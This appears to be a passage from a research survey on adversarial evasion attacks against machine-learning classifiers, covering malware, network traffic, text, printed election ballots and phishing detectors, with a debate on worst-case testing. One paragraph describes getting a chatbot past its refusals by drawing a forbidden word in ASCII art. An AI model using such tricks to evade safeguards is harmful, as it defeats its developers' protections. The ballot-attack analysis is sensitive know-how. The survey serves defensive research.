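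For an image attack with a fixed budget, A(x) is the set of valid images within ε of x. For other types of input, A(x) may have no simple formula.

Malware must still do its damage after an attacker modifies it. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that changing a single byte can crash a program, and that replacing a call to `WriteFile()` with `ReadFile()` changes what it does. They also ask which replacement for `WriteFile()` would count as small. `ReadFile()` performs a different operation on the same kind of object, while `RegSetValueEx()` performs a similar operation on a different kind. These calls have no natural distance between them, so a gradient step of 0.1 toward either replacement has no meaning.

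Programs also vary in length from kilobytes to gigabytes, whereas an image classifier can resize every picture to the same dimensions. Cutting a program to a fixed length could remove the malicious code. If an attacker hides that code near the end of a harmless 100 MB file, the shortened version may be identical to the shortened harmless file.

Some changes are also much easier to make than others. Adding text to the end of a program is simple, but adding system calls without breaking it takes special tools. The L0 norm doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only how many features change.

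The features of network traffic depend on each other. Suppose a detector records that a connection sent 10 packets and 1,000 bytes, with an average of 100 bytes per packet. If an attacker changes only the packet count to 20, the resulting features describe traffic that can't exist, because 1,000 bytes across 20 packets would average 50. The smallest perturbation in L0, which changes a single feature, is therefore useless to the attacker. Ennaji and colleagues add that real traffic must follow the rules of its protocol, and that any delay the attacker introduces may look suspicious.

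Tabular data, including many network traffic records, often mix numbers with categories. A common encoding gives each category option its own entry, so TCP is (1, 0, 0), UDP is (0, 1, 0) and ICMP is (0, 0, 1). Every switch between two protocols then has an L2 length of √2, regardless of how hard it would be to make. A small gradient step gives something like (0.9, 0.1, 0), which corresponds to no protocol.

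Text is made of separate words or characters, and an attacker's changes have to preserve its meaning. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a forbidden word drawn in ASCII art, which uses characters to form a picture of the letters. A chatbot that refuses a request containing the ordinary word may answer the same request with the word drawn instead. The two inputs mean the same, but a character-by-character comparison would show almost nothing in common.

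Attackers can still use gradients in these fields if they build the restrictions into the attack. FENCE, which Vassilev and colleagues cite, uses gradients while respecting the dependencies between features. Another method they cite learns the rules from data as logical formulas and moves each candidate input to a point that satisfies them. Both studies found that attacks taken directly from image research produced inputs that couldn't exist.

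The attacker also has to translate the attack's feature changes into changes to an actual file or connection. Even valid feature values may be hard to turn back into a working program. An attacker can avoid this step by modifying the program directly and checking the result, but each candidate then takes longer to produce.

### Printed ballots

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada et al., March 2026) compares norms for perturbations that have to survive printing and scanning. The classifiers detect whether a voter has filled in the small oval beside a candidate's name. The attacker compromises a ballot printer and adds faint marks to blank ovals so that the classifier counts them as votes.

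White-box access is realistic here, because US standards for voting equipment forbid manufacturers to keep their specifications proprietary. (Kamal and colleagues attacked their own models, not any system used in US elections.)

The study ran six attacks on four models: Auto-PGD under L∞, L1 and L2, and three sparse versions of PGD. Six election-security experts looked at printed examples, and their majority vote on which changes were imperceptible set the limits. These were 16/255 for L∞, 20 for L1, 2 for L2 and a single pixel for plain L0. Setting the limits this way makes the comparison fairer than choosing them arbitrarily. The limits still allow very different amounts of total change, since changing all 2,000 pixels by the L∞ limit gives an L1 distance of about 125, compared with the L1 limit of 20.

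The table shows robust accuracy on 500 blank and 500 filled ovals, first for the digital images and then for the same images after printing and scanning.

| Model | L∞, digital | L∞, printed | L1, digital | L1, printed | L2, digital | L2, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 0% | 94.6% |
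| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97.1% | 0% | 98.9% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

An accuracy of 50% may be a complete success for the attacker. Kamal and colleagues note that models commonly misread every blank oval while reading every filled one correctly, which is enough for an attacker who wants extra votes.

The researchers conclude that L2 and L∞ attacks work best on digital images, and L1 and L2 attacks work best in print. Their data support the claim about digital images better than the claim about print. L1 attacks produced the lowest printed accuracy on three models, but on CaiT they beat L2 by only 0.2 percentage points. On ResNet-20, the L1 attack had almost no effect in print, with accuracy at 97.1%, compared with 97.6% for printed ovals without an attack. The evidence that L1 works best in print therefore comes mainly from VGG-16.

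Digital tests can be a very poor guide to how well attacks work in print. Every attack in the table reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 0% on digital images, but none greatly reduced it on printed ones. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of norm, since CaiT remained vulnerable in print under all three norms.

Kamal and colleagues also found that the attacks that worked were not the ones the printer reproduced most faithfully. By two of three measures, printing changed the single-pixel L0 perturbations least, but all four models classified every one of those printed images correctly.

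The attacker's real goal is to change the result of the election, which takes more than one misread oval. Let p be the share of votes for the rightful winner and Δ the winner's lead over the attacker's candidate. Each altered ballot gives the attacker's candidate a vote if the voter left the contest blank, and spoils the ballot if the voter chose the rightful winner. On average this shifts the margin by 1 + Δ − p, so the share of ballots that the attacker has to alter for an even chance of winning is

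$$\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta-p}$$

If the winner has 50% of the vote and the attacker's candidate has 48%, the required share of ballots is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. With 100,000 ballots, a 95% chance of success requires about 4.8%. Both figures assume that every printed perturbation works and that officials discard ballots with two marks. The attack is much weaker if officials inspect those ballots by hand.

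### Evidence from real attacks

The best-known field evidence comes from a commercial detector that identifies phishing pages by their appearance. Human analysts decide when its models cannot classify a page with confidence. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 such pages and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none of the adversarial pages appeared to come from an optimisation algorithm.

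Dividing 100 by 4,600 doesn't show how common evasion is. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues put the number of uncertain pages at about 9,000 for July 2022 alone. They say that most were unlike anything in the training data and that they looked closely at only a small subset of the rest.

The sample could also have missed the strongest attacks, because it contains only pages whose classification was uncertain. A skilled attacker would try to get a page classified as harmless with high confidence, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues recommended aiming for high-confidence misclassification, and Carlini and Wagner's margin κ serves the same purpose.

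Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. In their presentation, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get the service to accept false driving licences, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues count these as evasion attacks, although the wig scheme didn't require computing a perturbation. The more technical examples they list, such as a universal attack on Cylance's malware detector, were demonstrations by researchers.

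In a larger study published in August 2025, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues ran phishing detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no login form, so the detector's later stages had nothing to check. Others had no logo, or a logo in different colours. One imitation of Facebook wrote the name in capital letters, which changes a large share of the logo's pixels but could easily fool a visitor in a hurry.

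The attackers may not have made these changes to fool a detector. A phisher might leave out a logo through carelessness, and many of the systems that Ji and colleagues tested came from research papers, so few attackers would have had them in mind. The study does show that such changes are enough to fool a detector. Computed perturbations on logos also fooled several detectors in the study and transferred between them. Attackers could therefore use optimisation against such systems, but they have easier options.

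Perturbation norms can't measure some kinds of evasion. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studies messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that overcomes *cloaking*, in which a site shows a harmless page to automated visitors and the real one to victims. Even a perfectly robust classifier can miss such a site because it never receives the malicious page.

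Researchers still disagree about how much gradients matter outside the laboratory. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see the model or query it freely. It describes the most practical threat as blind changes, which need no knowledge or queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient-guided attack but also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. The two searches are otherwise similar, so an attacker without gradients may be able to partly compensate by making more attempts.

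### The case for testing the worst case

The usual defence of white-box research is that it tests for the worst case, as Vassilev and colleagues note, rather than predicting what attackers will do. A model that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less. A test based on what attackers know today might be out of date as soon as they learn something new or someone leaks the model's parameters.

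This is a good argument about knowledge, and full knowledge is plausible in some settings. Voting standards require openness, and anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.

The argument is much weaker for norms. A white-box test with an L∞ limit of 8/255 covers attackers with any level of knowledge, but only if their changes stay within that limit. Cropping a logo or writing it in capitals goes far beyond it, so a model could pass the test and still fail against the phishers in Ji and colleagues' data. To cover them, an evaluator would have to search for the worst case among the changes that attackers can make, which means working out A(x) for each application.

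Apruzzese and colleagues make a different objection, based on cost. They argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that a company with a limited budget will deal with the most likely threats first. They therefore value defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A company can accept this and still want a white-box test. If a cheap defence blocks cropping and blurring, attackers who relied on them have a reason to try something harder.
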